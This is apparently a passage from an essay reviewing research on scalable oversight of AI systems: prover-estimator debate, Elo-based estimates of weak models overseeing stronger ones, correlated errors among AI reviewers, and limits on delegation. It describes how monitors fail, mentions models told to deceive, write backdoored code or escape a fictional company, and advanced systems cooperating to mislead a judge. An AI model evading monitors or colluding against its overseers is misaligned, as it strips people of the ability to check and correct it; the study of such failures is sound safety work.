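In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice must pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and they then debate that sub-claim in the same way. If Alice has hidden an error so well that she cannot find it herself, she also cannot show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, so Bob wins. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average without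 much more computing effort than Alice.

Alice can also lose when she is right. Suppose her conclusion holds only if a hundred independent steps are all true. If Bob puts each at 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to about 37%. The method therefore guarantees a win for a truthful Alice only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in these probabilities do not overturn it. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem that has since been corrected.

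This amounts to a strict burden of proof, where the judge rejects whatever the prover cannot show robustly. This rule would block less than a regulator that refused everything it could not verify, because many true arguments are stable.

The theory assumes that the judge can answer the simple final questions well enough, and recent experiments have begun to test this assumption. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) both give their conclusions in their titles. If the second result holds up, companies that replace human judges with small models to save money would lose much of the benefit of debate.

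### How much a capability gap costs

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker AI model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They had models of different strengths play four games against each other and rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win ten of every eleven games. They used the results to estimate the overseer's chances of success against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

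| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two stronger debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. It is more encouraging that more capable judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, attackers gained more from ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

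Those estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next. If G is the overseer's rating at a game and H is the attacker's, the overseer wins a single stage with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Overseeing a stronger system through intermediate models works only if every stage succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that ratings at the oversight game rise point for point with general ability, and that an overseer leads an attacker of equal general ability by 400 points. Against a system 400 points stronger, the overseer is level and wins 50% of the time. With a model halfway between them, the overseer at each of the two stages leads by 200 points and wins 76% of the time, so both stages succeed 58% of the time. But small steps help only when checking is already easier than deceiving.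 If the game favours neither side, checking the stronger system directly succeeds 9% of the time, and going through the intermediate model succeeds only 6% of the time.

The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, the sabotage was often obvious to humans, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The debates also assumed that the two sides would really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The differences in odds between tasks will probably hold up longer than any single percentage.

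### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is useful when it catches what the first one missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. Other things being equal, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points, so choosing a reviewer from a rival company does little to reduce shared mistakes.

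The same study had models grade each other. A grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong. An AI reviewer weaker than the agent it reviews may therefore reject good work as well as approve bad work.

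Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models and showed that AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and free-form work might show a different pattern.

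*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that AI models still tend to make the same errors. It compared forecasts by models from three leading companies and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.2 they will both miss about 3%, and with 0.77 about 8%, which is hardly better than having one reviewer.

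Voting does not solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably identify it.

People can tell AI reviewers what to check, which adding more AI reviewers cannot do. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that AI monitors did far worse than they could have on a simple checking task, but much better once the researchers told them what to compare. Regulators have the same difficulty when they don't know which document to ask for.

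### Whether the precedents transfer

Someone who thinks the human precedents transfer to AI agents can point out that most of the reviewers in the eleven failures compared earlier lacked a fact, not the ability to use it. Facts about an AI agent's conduct are easier to get, because people can log, copy and rerun it. Outside records can refute a brilliant agent as well as an ordinary finance director, since greater intelligence would not have put the missing €1.9 billion into two Philippine banks. People also judge experts who know more than they do. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play each other. Reviewers will also have AI systems helping them.

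One reason to doubt that lessons from past oversight failures transfer to more capable agents is how long those failures lasted. Some took more than ten years to come to light, often through outsiders or by accident, and many of the remedies came afterwards. Learning this way depends on surviving the failures. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it breaks down when people judge whether a powerful AI system is safe, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A clean record also gives reviewers little reassurance if the agent's remaining errors are the kind they cannot see.

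Both arguments seem right, but about different decisions. The precedents should transfer fairly well where people can quickly check an account against outside records and repair the damage from a mistake, but they transfer badly where the judgement is fuzzy and the damage would be permanent.

### Limiting what people delegate

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Better tools for reviewers can narrow the gap by increasing the oversight a process gets. Delegating less, or delegating only work that people can check or undo, narrows it by reducing the oversight needed.

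Suppose a transport ministry asks an AI agent to find dangerous bridges. An engineer can visit every bridge the agent names, so the ministry can safely let it add bridges to the inspection list. Letting it remove bridges is much riskier, because nobody would then visit the dangerous ones it removed by mistake. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but in the second the ministry depends on it to report every dangerous bridge.

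Limits like this are hard to maintain. Even tasks that look well defined require judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues show with automated safety testing, where an agent decides which behaviour to look for and how to present the results. Organisations also have reasons to delegate more, since checking takes time and money. A limit can also remain formally in place after it has stopped working. An official who must approve five hundred recommendations a day still has formal authority over them, but in practice the agent makes most of the decisions.

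*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need to intervene, including permission, expertise, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and an intervention that is still feasible. Permission is the easiest to write into a rule, while understanding is probably the first to be lost as the volume of work grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes auditing how well people understand what their AI systems produce. The paper also found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight method in production.
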